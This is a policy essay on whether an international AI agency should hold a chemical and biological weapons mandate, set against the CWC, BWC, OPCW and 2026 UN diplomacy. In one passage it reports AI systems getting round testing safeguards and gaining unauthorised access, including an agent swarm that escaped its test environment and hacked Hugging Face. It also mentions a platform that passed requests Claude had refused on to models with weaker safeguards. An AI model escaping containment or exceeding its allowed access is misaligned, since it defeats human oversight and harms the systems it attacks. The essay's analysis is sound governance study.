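# Whether an international AI agency should hold a chemical and biological weapons mandate

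## What is being decided, and the terms it depends on

An international AI agency is a proposed intergovernmental body that would set standards for advanced artificial intelligence and check that states and companies meet them. None with these powers exists yet. One of the dangers such an agency would face is that an AI system could help someone make a chemical or biological weapon. Governments banned both kinds of weapon decades ago in two treaties, and the chemical treaty has its own agency with inspectors. A new AI body would therefore work in an area that these treaties and that agency already cover.

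Suppose testers find that a new AI model gives people with little training real help in making a nerve agent, or helps a skilled biologist make a virus spread more easily. Which international body should they tell, who should judge whether the finding is right, and who should act on it? Governments could give these jobs to the new agency, leave them with the institutions that serve the chemical and biological weapons treaties, or divide them.

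Companies already make a version of this decision themselves. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), by Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, describes misuse that the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. Five of the cases could have supported biological weapons development. Their subjects, listed in Singh's *Anthropic says it blocked AI use linked to biological weapons research* (2026), included adapting bird flu to mammals, studying orthopoxviruses (the group that includes smallpox) and redesigning toxins by computer. Anthropic banned the accounts, withheld the names of the institutions, countries and techniques, and shared what it had learned with "authorities and industry partners, where appropriate". That wording leaves open whether it told any international body.

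Views differ widely on where such findings belong. Khotcholava (2026) argued in *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention to address the biothreat spectrum*, an article for the UN's disarmament research institute, that measures to strengthen the existing biological treaty must cover AI-enabled risks. Lewis (2026), in *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons*, dismissed calls for an international agreement on the use of AI to make biological weapons as "disconnected from reality". If Lewis is right, states will not negotiate a new mandate (the tasks and powers that a founding text gives an international body). But the older treaties would still be in force, and their members would still have to decide what to do with a finding like the one above.

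### The two treaties and the agency in The Hague

The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) entered into force on 29 April 1997. Its members promise never to develop, produce, acquire, stockpile, keep, transfer or use chemical weapons, or to help anyone else do so. They must also destroy any chemical weapons and chemical weapons factories they have. The Arms Control Association counts 193 member states. Israel has signed the treaty but not ratified it, while Egypt, North Korea and South Sudan have done neither.

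The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), in The Hague, implements the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC). All members sit in its Conference, a smaller Executive Council supervises the work between sessions, and a permanent secretariat employs the inspectors, who check the destruction of declared weapons and visit industrial plants. According to *Information About the Convention*, a guide from India's national authority for the treaty (NACWC), a state that owns chemical weapons pays both for destroying them and for the OPCW's checks.

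The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) is older and much shorter, with only 15 articles. Governments began signing it in April 1972, and it took effect in March 1975. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 had already prohibited the use of biological weapons, but not their possession. BWC members may not develop, produce, stockpile, acquire, keep or transfer such weapons, and must destroy any they hold. Sources differ on the number of members. The UN Office for Disarmament Affairs' page *Biological Weapons Convention* lists 189, plus four states that have signed but not joined. *The Biological Weapons Convention* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, also gives 189. *Biological weapons and health security threats*, from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), gives 190 after Comoros and Kiribati joined in 2025.

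The BWC has no inspectorate. Its members hold a review conference every five years, and for 2023 to 2026 they agreed to meet for three days each year (UNIDIR, 2026). Between meetings, they are served by a small UN office in Geneva, the Implementation Support Unit. A member that suspects a breach can ask the UN Security Council to investigate. So there is almost nowhere to send the finding about the virus, whereas the finding about the nerve agent would obviously go to The Hague, even if nobody there has a clear power to act on it.

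### The general purpose criterion

Both treaties base their bans on the purpose, type and quantity of a substance rather than on a closed list. Article II of the CWC defines all "toxic chemicals and their precursors" as chemical weapons "except where intended for purposes not prohibited under this Convention". The exception applies only if the "types and quantities are consistent with such purposes". A toxic chemical is one whose "chemical action on life processes" can cause death, temporary incapacitation or permanent harm to people or animals, and a precursor is an ingredient that reacts to form one. Article I of the BWC similarly bans "microbial or other biological agents, or toxins whatever their origin or method of production" in types and quantities that have "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". It also bans weapons and equipment designed to deliver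 them for hostile purposes or in armed conflict.

Under what lawyers call the general purpose criterion, whether a substance is a weapon depends on the purpose for which someone holds it. The kind and amount of the substance are evidence of that purpose.

OPCW's *What is a Chemical Weapon?* states that any chemical intended for weapons purposes counts as a chemical weapon, even if it is not on the CWC's three schedules, the lists of chemicals that members must declare and inspectors monitor. The annex containing the schedules also states that they "do not constitute a definition of chemical weapons". Chlorine is the standard example. Waterworks disinfect drinking water with it, industry uses it in enormous amounts, and it is on none of the schedules. But an army that released it over an enemy trench, as armies did in the First World War, would be using a chemical weapon under the present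 definition.

A laboratory developing an anthrax vaccine, for example, may keep live cultures of the bacterium, because it needs them for a prophylactic purpose. If it grew and dried far more than any vaccine trial could use, its government would be in breach of the BWC, even if nobody had built a bomb or sprayer to spread the material.

Under this criterion, both definitions apply whatever the origin of the substance, so a new molecule or virus proposed by an AI model is banned as soon as someone makes it for hostile use. Bijl, Cürük and Ding conclude in *The INTENT Framework* that AI-designed pathogens already fall within the BWC's definition and that states do not need a new one. The chemical ban likewise covers every toxic chemical intended for hostile use, but routine declarations and inspections depend largely on the schedules, and an AI-designed nerve agent could fall outside the chemical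 families listed there.

The criterion is also weak because it requires someone to establish intent. Bijl and colleagues call malicious intent almost impossible to prove in biology, where vaccine research and weapons research can use the same strains and equipment. They would instead grade facilities on what an auditor can see, such as unexplained stocks or a refusal to accept audits.

Even with a better test of intent, the treaties would have another gap. They ban substances, munitions and equipment, which do not include written instructions or the model that wrote them. The provisions that come closest to covering these are the promise not to assist anyone in making such weapons and the duty to prevent their making on one's own territory. The wording does not settle whether a government breaches either obligation when it lets a company release a model that gives dangerous help.

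### State programmes and everyone else

Diplomats wrote both treaties with national weapons programmes in mind, and the parties to them are states. If someone tries to make a toxin in a rented flat, the treaties affect that person only through the country's government, which must prohibit and prevent such work. Article IV of the BWC imposes this duty, and the CWC likewise obliges its members to make sure that people under their jurisdiction use toxic chemicals only for permitted purposes.

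Much of the concern about AI is about misuse by individuals. LBC's *AI could give terrorists access to bioweapons if guardrails fail* reports a speech on 13 October 2026 in which Ken McCallum, the head of MI5, Britain's domestic security service, described two risks. AI could give "comparatively low sophistication actors" knowledge that terrorists have long wanted and found hard to obtain, and it could generate pathogens that nobody has seen before. He presented these dangers as not yet realised, so his speech is evidence of what a security service worries about, not of any attack in preparation. He also announced an AI Threat Assessment Centre inside MI5. Its location is significant because police and intelligence officers usually handle misuse by individuals, and they seldom work with disarmament diplomats.

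The first part of the opening question would be easy to answer if every case were clearly either a lone offender or a secret state programme. The police of the country concerned would handle a lone offender, and other states would handle a secret state programme, since a government is unlikely to report itself.

The Anthropic cases are harder to classify. One user sought help with a grant application for work to make the mosquito-borne chikungunya virus more transmissible and better at evading immunity. The application described the researchers as civilians, but Singh reports that the company linked the project to a military research institute. Andrew Weber of the Council on Strategic Risks, who read Anthropic's report before its release, saw state sponsorship in the findings, according to The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*. The company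 was more cautious. It described the users as working scientists and said it could not "assert that they intended harm", according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*. Military laboratories also do defensive research, which the BWC permits. A company that sees only the part of a project that appears in its chat logs can't reliably tell which authority should handle the case.

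### Three kinds of AI system

The phrase "AI model" in the opening example could refer to quite different things.

General-purpose models, such as Claude, are mostly large language models. They learn from huge amounts of text and can answer scientific questions, plan work, write software and suggest why an experiment failed. Frontier AI usually means the most capable of these models at a given time. The risk of general-purpose models comes from their breadth, because one system can advise someone on many stages of a project, even if that person does not know what to ask.

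Biological design tools learn from biological data, such as protein or genome sequences, and predict or propose new ones. A researcher might ask for a protein that binds to a certain target and receive a ranked set of candidates. The user generally needs training to frame the request and a laboratory to test whether any candidate works.

Chemical generative models do similar work with small molecules. They learn patterns in known chemical structures and propose new structures, which a second program usually scores for properties such as strength, stability or toxicity. Drug developers use the toxicity score to discard harmful candidates, but someone who wanted a toxic chemical could use the same score to find one. Chemists therefore regard these models as dual-use, meaning useful for both peaceful and hostile purposes.

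What an overseer can do depends a good deal on who runs the system. Anthropic could detect its five cases because users sent their requests to servers it controlled. Research groups often publish specialised design tools for anyone to download, and then no company has logs to inspect or accounts to close. The kind of system also matters, because chemical generative models fall mainly in the field of the CWC and biological design tools in that of the BWC. Toxins, which are poisons from living organisms, fall under both. A general-purpose model can be asked about anything, so neither treaty community covers it alone. This is an argument for an AI agency, though a weaker one for specialised tools. The boundary between general-purpose and specialised systems is not firm, since the users in Anthropic's cases worked on toxin redesign with a general-purpose model.

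### Six tasks inside one mandate

A chemical and biological weapons mandate contains at least six jobs, and a state might sensibly want different institutions to do different ones. Proposals often present these jobs as a single mandate that a body either has or lacks.

1. Setting standards: deciding which tests developers must run, what safeguards they need, and at what capability threshold, a stated level of ability, extra precautions begin. In the chikungunya case the user had come through an intermediary platform that passed on requests refused by Claude to models with looser safeguards. One company's strictness achieves little if its competitors don't share it.

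2. Testing models: measuring what a system can contribute to a weapon. The central quantity is uplift, or how much better a person does at a harmful task with AI than without it. Testers need to know both AI and weapons science, and they need access to the model, sometimes with its safeguards switched off.

3. Holding dangerous information: storing test questions, results and incident reports whose spread could itself help an attacker. Specialists call true information of this sort an information hazard. Anthropic kept its techniques secret for this reason, presumably, and any international body that received the full file would have to protect it from outsiders and decide which of its own members could read it.

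4. Interpreting the prohibition: saying whether a given agent, activity or piece of assistance falls under the ban. Disputes of this type are older than AI. In 1996 Cuba accused the United States of spreading a crop pest from an aircraft, and in the BWC meetings that followed, according to Bijl and colleagues, Denmark and the Netherlands took the position that the treaty did not cover insects.

5. Verifying and investigating: checking, by declarations, inspections or technical means, that states or companies keep their commitments, and finding out what happened when somebody suspects a breach. The caseload could be heavy. Scripps News' *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons* reports that the company found about 35 research efforts of possible concern in 30 days of activity, without knowing whether any of the people meant harm.

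6. Helping states: assisting governments with laws, training and detection, and with the response to an attack. The BWC contains promises of assistance to members exposed to danger through a violation and of exchange for peaceful purposes. Poorer countries in particular may ask what they gain from a regime that otherwise consists of restrictions.

Testing models and keeping dangerous results secret are hard to separate, because whoever tests a model will possess those results, at least for a time. Interpretation is different, because a treaty's members, acting together, have the authority to settle what it means. Members of the Biological Weapons Convention have used their review conferences to agree on additional understandings of the text. A new AI agency could offer them a technical opinion on an AI-designed organism, but that opinion would not bind them unless they agreed to be bound.

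### Expertise, duplication and legitimacy

The first test is expertise, meaning whether the institution has the people, laboratories and secure facilities that this task needs, or a realistic way to get them soon. The test is about this task rather than general reputation, since excellent machine-learning engineers may be unable to say whether a suggested synthesis would work, and a veteran weapons inspector may never have tested a language model. Plans on paper should count for little. Bijl and colleagues concede that their own scheme would require trained auditors, data systems and evaluation protocols, "none of which currently exist under the BWC".

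Judging whether an agency would duplicate existing work means asking whether another body already has the authority to do the task and actually does it, and if so, what a second body would add. Authority alone doesn't establish duplication, because an institution can hold a power for decades and rarely use it. Overlap can be useful, as when two laboratories test the same model independently and catch each other's errors. But it would be harmful if two bodies gave conflicting rulings on whether a research project is lawful, because a government could follow the one it preferred.

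Legitimacy concerns whether states accept a body's right to decide. It depends on the body's legal basis, on whether the states affected by a decision are members, and on whether they have agreed to a procedure for decisions of this kind. The CWC and BWC do well on membership, since the United States and China, home to many of the leading AI developers, belong to both. But their governments accepted rules about weapons, chemicals and biological agents, and never agreed that an international official could examine a company's unreleased model. On procedure, Bijl and colleagues want member states to decide collectively on the schedule of visits to facilities, partly to avoid the appearance of bias.

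These tests can conflict, and how much each one matters depends on the task. Expertise matters most for testing models, because members' acceptance of a body does not make its results accurate. Interpreting a ban depends more on acceptance, since even an excellent opinion will not settle a dispute if half the members reject the institution that issued it. When the information is dangerous, duplication also adds a security risk, because the material could leak from any archive that holds it.

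## The September 2026 call for an international AI institution

In September 2026 the leaders of twenty countries called for an institution that could take on some of these tasks. Norway and Finland launched the appeal, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), on 21 September, as heads of state gathered in New York for the UN General Assembly. Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, are the first signatories. The text, posted on the Finnish president's website, is about a page long, and only part of one sentence concerns a new institution.

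### What the leaders asked for

The leaders want companies to adopt transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before release and independent evaluators who have enough access to judge the risks. They want governments and regional organisations to coordinate standards, tell one another about serious safety incidents, and make sure that countries in every region can draw on scientific expertise and "trusted evaluation". They also want UN members to "build on existing international mechanisms" and explore creating an institution "able to set standards, enable verification, and convene states when capability thresholds are crossed".

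Setting standards is the clearest of these functions. The word "enable" weakens the verification function, because the institution could meet it by agreeing on test methods or accrediting national institutes, without ever sending its own inspectors. Companies and outside evaluators remain responsible for testing models, and governments are responsible for helping poorer countries. The leaders did not give the institution the power to delay a model's release or a role in interpreting the weapons treaties.

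Convening states is the function closest to an emergency response, but first somebody has to define the threshold, run the test, decide that a model has crossed it and notify the institution. The leaders left all of these steps open, along with what the states could do once they met. The states might agree on common safeguards or only share information. For now the signatories support exploring the idea, which a government can do without giving up any power.

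### No mention of chemical or biological weapons

The call mentions neither chemical nor biological weapons. The leaders described dangers seen that summer, when AI systems had got round testing safeguards, exploited vulnerabilities and gained unauthorised access to real systems. In July a swarm of agents built by OpenAI, the American developer of ChatGPT, had left its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), a review of the week by New York University's Center on International Cooperation, lists that attack among the events behind the diplomatic activity. Such cases concern computer security and human control over AI. Someone who asks a chatbot for help with a toxin poses a different problem, because a chatbot that helps is doing what its user wants.

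A signatory could read the omission in two ways. The leaders wrote of "serious risks to safety and security", which surely include help with a weapon of mass destruction, so their "capability thresholds" could cover a model's ability to give such help. But a government could also take the instruction to build on existing mechanisms as a reason to leave weapons to the OPCW and the members of the BWC. Some leaders may not have considered those bodies at all, and may have taken "existing mechanisms" to mean only the UN's two AI mechanisms, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which assesses evidence, and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where states discuss it.

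The difference would matter as soon as testers found a model that helps a skilled biologist make a virus spread more easily. On the broad reading, their government would report the finding and the institution would convene its members. Every member would then learn that such a model existed, and a few might want the details in order to misuse them. The leaders asked for shared reporting of serious incidents but did not say who could see what information. On the narrow reading, the government could turn only to the weapons treaties, which offer almost nowhere to report a finding about a virus.

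### Who signed, and who did not

The 22 signatories at launch were Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, and leaders or foreign ministers of 20 countries, including two from Finland. Eleven of the countries are European: Norway, Finland, Denmark, Estonia, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands and Spain. The others are Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Singapore, South Africa, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. When the Dutch government published the text a day later, Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes call from 21 countries and the EU*, counted 21 countries. Another government may have joined overnight, since the statement remains open for endorsement, or the count may include Finland twice.

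Stanciuc noted that the United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India were all missing on 22 September. Their absence means different things for different countries. Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, had said that week that he wanted to broker a global AI agreement during Britain's coming presidency of the G20 group of large economies. France was about to chair a Security Council meeting on AI, where its foreign minister asked for more international regulation.

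The plan's greatest weakness is the lack of American and Chinese signatures. Most of the leading AI developers work in those two countries, and a body without the United States and China would have no right to examine an unreleased model there. Its members would have some influence over the sale of models on their own territory, and the European Commission already has legal powers over general-purpose models in the EU, but both fall far short of international verification.

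The OPCW includes every CWC member, among them all twenty signatory countries and the six large absentees. If the new institution ruled that some AI assistance breached the ban on chemical weapons, most CWC members would have had no say.

*We can't wait for an AI crisis before taking action*, an article on the National University of Singapore's website, answers the objection about membership by arguing for starting with a coalition of committed states, scientific institutions, civil society and responsible companies, "building legitimacy over time". On this view, waiting for unanimity would mean paralysis, and an agency could give a global home to the evaluation methods that national AI institutes are already developing together. The argument is convincing for test methods, which outsiders can adopt because they work, but much less convincing for accusations. A state outside the coalition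 has little reason to accept its finding that a laboratory broke the BWC, however good the science.

### A former head of the OPCW

Four days before the Nordic appeal, TIME magazine published *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI*, an essay by Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, and Ahmet Üzümcü, who led the OPCW when it won the Nobel Peace Prize in 2013. The essay argues that governments have managed global risks before, from nuclear weapons to infectious diseases, and must now do the same for AI (Robinson and Üzümcü, 2026). Robinson had held this position for some time. *Mary Robinson reaffirms The Elders' call for global governance of AI* repeats a demand for an international AI safety body that The Elders, a group of former leaders, first made in May 2023. By November 2026 she had gone further, telling Irish radio that the world should "pause" AI and that she hoped a collapse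 of the AI bubble would give governments time to put proper structures in place, according to The Journal's *Mary Robinson says AI has 'gone far enough'*.

Üzümcü ran the OPCW, whose field a new body might enter, but his support for governing AI does not show that he would move chemical weapons work out of The Hague. The two precedents also lead to quite different institutions. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency visit nuclear sites and check declared material against the records, so an AI body that followed this pattern would need access to laboratories and computing centres. Under the international health rules, governments must notify the World Health Organization of dangerous outbreaks, and the organisation depends largely on their honesty. An AI body of this kind would need governments willing to report problems at their own companies. Neither precedent settles whether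 the AI body or the OPCW should assess a model that designs nerve agents. If anything, states' decision to give nuclear material and disease to separate specialised agencies favours keeping specialised work with specialists.

### The Security Council on 23 September

France used its presidency of the Security Council that month to convene ministers on AI. According to the Center on International Cooperation, it was the Council's first meeting devoted to the safety risks of increasingly capable systems, including the loss of human control. France argued that AI was a matter of peace and security because it makes dual-use knowledge easier to obtain in the cyber, biological and chemical domains. This linked AI to the two weapons treaties more directly than anything in the Nordic text. The Council already has a role in biological weapons, since BWC members can bring complaints to it. But China,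 France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States can each veto its decisions, so any one of them could block action over its own companies.

Four guests from outside government spoke first. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel, warned of catastrophic misuse, concentration of power, and loss of control over AI systems. He asked for a common definition of AI incidents and a shared way to report them, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). He also rejected the companies' claim that competition prevents them from slowing down. *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes him as saying, "They've told us they would slow down if they could. They can." Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, asked for common standards to measure what models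 can do, and for secure channels for governments and technical experts to share information about emerging threats. Clément Delangue of Hugging Face described how his company used AI to defend itself against the July attack.

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, was the most specific about weapons. He proposed that states begin with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. He also asked for evaluation and verification systems and an international mechanism to report serious incidents, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026).

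Amodei's ban would add little to the law as a prohibition, since the BWC already covers weapons designed with AI. It would need to include duties that the BWC lacks, such as requiring governments to have models tested before release or to report dangerous findings. Those duties would be the hard part of the negotiation, and countries willing to repeat the old ban might refuse them. Repeating the ban would also be risky, because BWC members that declined to sign a special rule for AI might later claim that the BWC had never covered AI-designed weapons.

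The ministers and ambassadors disagreed in familiar ways. The French foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, urged countries to write common rules within the UN and set up a global governance mechanism, according to *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对*, a report from Xinhua's Chinese service (尚 and 谭, 2026). Ed Miliband, the British foreign secretary, wanted more transparency from companies and better preparation for accidents. Russia's deputy representative accepted the aim of human control over AI but said that each state should choose its own controls. He added that any dialogue should be inclusive, between governments, and based on consensus. In practice, a consensus rule would give every participant a veto, making it very hard to convene a useful meeting about a participant's own laboratory.

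Fu Cong, China's ambassador, supported stronger regulation, emergency response and cross-border cooperation, and was the sharpest critic of American dominance. dpa-AFX's *China Rejects 'quest For Digital Hegemony'; US Dismisses Global AI Governance* reports that he accused unnamed "major Powers" of using monopoly to protect their technological edge and said that AI should not become a "rich people's game". He invited other countries to join China's own initiative for global AI governance. In July 2025, China's premier, Li Qiang, had already proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, with Shanghai as the suggested seat.

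China therefore disputes who founds international institutions and what they are for, not whether they should exist. It gives access to the technology as much weight as security. A Chinese-led organisation and a body that grew out of the Nordic appeal could easily exist side by side. If both set thresholds for biological assistance, a developer might meet one and fail the other.

### The case against a global body

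The American government made the fullest argument against such an institution. President Donald Trump told the General Assembly on 22 September that he rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. The next day Michael Kratsios, his science and technology adviser, told the Council that rapid progress was no reason to constrain the technology "with new global governance structures", and that international dialogue must not move toward them. "You cannot govern technology you do not understand," he said, according to The Indian Express' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*. He wanted the UN to help governments share best practices and build expertise at home.

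The argument is partly that rules written now by people who do not understand the systems may measure the wrong things and slow useful work, including medical research. It is also about accountability. Kratsios said that his government's primary responsibility was to make AI benefit its own citizens and to protect their liberty and way of life. Officials of an international agency answer to no electorate, so American voters could not remove them over a decision on a new model.

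The point about competence is weaker for chemical and biological weapons than for AI in general. Governments have controlled toxic chemicals and dangerous pathogens for decades and understand the harm well, but they have a poor understanding of how much a given model adds to an attacker's chances. This is a reason to work together on measuring it, which Kratsios's own formula of shared best practices would allow. National expertise also does little for a country that has no testing institute. Such a country has to rely on what others choose to tell it, and an epidemic that begins abroad may still reach it.

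The question of accountability is harder to answer. A state can consistently accept an international ban on a weapon and refuse to let outsiders examine its companies' most valuable products. The existing treaties do not require such access, but any serious verification under the Nordic appeal would. Without the US government's consent, a new body could see unreleased American models only if the companies allowed it, and they could withdraw that permission.

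The refusal does not rule out all cooperation. In September 2025 Trump had proposed using AI to help verify the BWC, and in the same week as the Council meeting the United States reached what the Center on International Cooperation calls a narrow deal with China on AI incidents. The public American position is consistent with Lewis's view that an international agreement on AI-made biological weapons is unrealistic, but the two governments can still agree on limited exchanges when both see a benefit. Fewer people would see dangerous information shared through a bilateral channel than through an agency, but nearly every other country would be left out.

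### Votes in the General Assembly

AI came up in 128 of the 194 statements in that September's General Debate, up from five statements four years earlier. Those counts measure attention, but the Assembly's votes are better evidence of what states will accept. In February 2026 the Assembly appointed forty experts to the scientific panel by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining, according to the UN meeting record. Secretary-General António Guterres called it "a foundational step toward global scientific understanding of AI" in the Associated Press' *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026). The panel can publish findings but cannot compel companies or governments to act, which probably explains much of the support.

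UN officials pressed for something stronger. In September, human rights chief Volker Türk asked for binding rules and independent verification of the industry (Kumari, *UN rights chief warns unchecked AI can pose 'existential risk' to humanity*). On 23 November, Guterres told a conference in Barbados that member states should develop a "principles-based multilateral framework for AI risk management" within a year. He also wanted "independent and credible oversight" behind it, according to the Times of Israel's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). The UN's advisory body had stopped short of recommending an agency in 2024, and such a framework would not necessarily create one either, since states could give the oversight to a review panel or an existing institution.

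A day later the Assembly's Second Committee, which deals with economic and development questions, approved a Russian draft resolution on the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue. Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua co-sponsored it, and Brazil, India and China voted in favour, as 72news.ru's *Комитет ГА ООН одобрил российскую резолюцию об искусственном интеллекте* (2026) reports. The draft affirms the UN's central role in the global discussion of AI, warns against a monopoly by a handful of companies and states, and calls for wider access for developing countries, according to Vedomosti's *В Генассамблее ООН приняли резолюцию по ИИ, предложенную Россией* (2026).

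The committee approved the draft by 79 votes to 57. The Russian reports give 42 abstentions, while EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026), citing a UN press release, gives 47. It also gives 47 abstentions for a trade resolution at the same meeting, so one of those figures may be an error. The 79 supporters were well under half of the UN's 193 members.

Those votes, 79 in favour and 57 against, do not show which states supported an AI agency. Norway voted against the draft although it had just launched the call for an international institution. Ireland spoke against it for the European Union, and Canada, speaking also for Australia and New Zealand, described its objections as mainly procedural. All of these countries except New Zealand had signed the Nordic appeal. Russia, which sponsored the draft, had told the Security Council two months earlier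 that states should set their own controls.

Much of the argument was about which UN bodies should handle which issues, and any new AI body would face the same dispute. Ireland complained that the draft would influence a separate UN process on digital policy before the substantive talks there had begun. Mexico voted yes but asked members to respect the mandates the Assembly had already given to the panel and the dialogue. Russia replied that it was not duplicating anything. If delegations are this protective of the mandates of two young advisory bodies, OPCW members are likely to be wary of a new body that interprets the ban on chemical weapons.

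Poorer countries raised a different objection. Zambia abstained because nobody had secured the money for developing countries to take a meaningful part in the next Global Dialogue. Cuba wanted developing countries to have a real role in writing the rules. A body with universal membership could still lose these countries' trust if only rich states could afford to send experts to its technical meetings. Losing that trust would also hurt its work on biological risk, because it would need health ministries everywhere to report what they see.

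The draft was due to go to the full Assembly in December. Adopting it would do little to settle who deals with weapons, because the sponsors expressly excluded military uses of AI. A state laboratory that used a model to design a toxin weapon would fall outside the draft, while a civilian who did the same might fall within it. As the chikungunya case showed, a company may be unable to tell whether a user is a civilian or works for a state laboratory.

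## Detailed designs for an international AI agency

Researchers have written much fuller designs for an AI agency than governments have. The leaders who signed the September 2026 appeal specified no capability threshold, as Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) pointed out. Treaty drafters have to choose what triggers oversight, such as the computing power used to build a model, what the model can do, or what people use it for. They also have to decide what officials may do once a model triggers it, and whose votes can stop them. Those choices affect whether the agency would ever deal with a nerve agent or an altered virus, even if its designers were mainly worried about something else.

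### Four institutions, and one that certifies governments

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) divides the work among four possible bodies. A Commission on Frontier AI would bring experts together to agree on the evidence, much as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change does for the climate. An Advanced AI Governance Organization would set safety standards, help governments apply them and possibly monitor compliance. A Frontier AI Collaborative would give poorer countries access to advanced systems, and an AI Safety Project would give researchers computing resources and models for safety work. Several of the paper's authors worked at Google DeepMind or OpenAI, two of the companies that such bodies would oversee.

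The paper lists chemistry and synthetic biology among the abilities that malicious people could misuse across borders, and notes that AI systems could already reinvent dangerous chemicals in 2023. The commission could assess this danger, and the governance organisation could write safeguards against it. The collaborative would have the most difficulty, because its purpose is to spread advanced AI, and a general-purpose model that helps a country develop medicines may also help someone there develop a toxin. Ho and colleagues recognise this problem and want the collaborative to have a clear mandate and strict control over who gets its models.

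Ho and colleagues mention the chemical and biological weapons treaties in a footnote, as measures aimed at "specific downstream issues", meaning the harm rather than the AI system. Later they note that states found verification hard to negotiate for the CWC and failed to agree on it for the BWC. They give the OPCW no task, and nobody at the governance organisation would have a duty to inform it of a dangerous result. But they leave open whether states should create new institutions or adapt old ones, so the OPCW could in principle take over part of the work.

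Ho and colleagues set no numerical trigger and no voting rule. They describe a range of monitoring options. States could report on their own compliance. An international body could check that governments have adopted and are enforcing the agreed rules, as the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) does for air safety. Or inspectors could look for large data centres and visit them. Ho and colleagues expect agreement to become harder as monitoring becomes more intrusive.

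According to the summary in *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024), *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager and colleagues, 2023) proposes an international body that would certify national regulators. Whether the body acts would then depend on a country's system of rules, regardless of which models its companies build. Ho and colleagues suggest that states could enforce certification by refusing AI imports from uncertified countries, as they refuse flights from places without ICAO certification.

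Under certification, national authorities would be responsible for chemical and biological risk. International officials would check whether each regulator makes companies test if their AI systems could help with weapons. The results could stay in the country where the tests took place, which would keep dangerous details out of an international archive. Certification would do little about a secret state programme. Countries without any testers would struggle to earn a certificate, or would earn one that means very little.

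### The advisory body and the framework convention

The UN's High-level Advisory Body on AI, an expert group appointed by the secretary-general, recommended a scientific panel and a regular policy dialogue in its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024). It did not recommend an agency for the time being, but it left open the possibility of a stronger institution with powers to monitor and verify if the risks became more serious. Governments promised the panel and the dialogue in the Global Digital Compact of 22 September 2024, and the General Assembly created both on 26 August 2025, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026).

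Under this arrangement, the panel can assess what scientists know about AI and biological weapons, but no model triggers oversight and no official can demand access to a model.

In September 2026, Singapore proposed a framework convention on AI. Garekar (2026), in *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety*, reports that the foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, thought it too late to ask for a safety pause and wanted institutions that could set safeguards and standards. In a framework convention, states usually agree on general aims first and add detailed protocols later. Chemical and biological misuse could have its own protocol, with a stated role for the OPCW and BWC members. The drawback is that states can join a framework and then spend years failing to agree on a protocol.

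Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, argue that governments can constrain both the development and the deployment of frontier AI in ways that outsiders can verify and audit. Including deployment is important here, because a person who wants help with a toxin usually turns to a model that its developer has already finished. The next steps at the UN are more modest: an informal General Assembly meeting on 15 December 2026 and the next Global Dialogue in May 2027, according to Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?*

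### A draft treaty triggered by computing power

The most complete text is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), fifteen draft articles with commentary by four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research organisation. They want states to halt progress towards artificial superintelligence (ASI), which they define as an AI so far beyond human ability that it could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Misuse by people is a secondary concern for them. An earlier draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), also relied on limiting computing power, and its preamble lists both human misuse and uncontrolled AI as sources of danger.

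Scher and colleagues measure computing power in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. A developer could train freely up to 10²² operations, but between 10²² and 10²⁴ it would need approval and would have to accept monitoring. Training above 10²⁴ would be illegal, as would using more than 10²³ operations to train an older model further. The 10²⁴ ceiling is low, since DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in 2025, took about four times as much. They would prefer limits based on what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training, so they use computing power as a substitute.

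A company planning a training run in the middle band would have to submit its code and data to a "Coalition Technical Body" and wait for written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site. Member countries would have to place every group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 processors, worth about $500,000 in 2025, in declared facilities open to inspectors. They would also ban research that makes training much cheaper. They could respond to a project heading for ASI with sanctions and, as a last resort, sabotage or military force.

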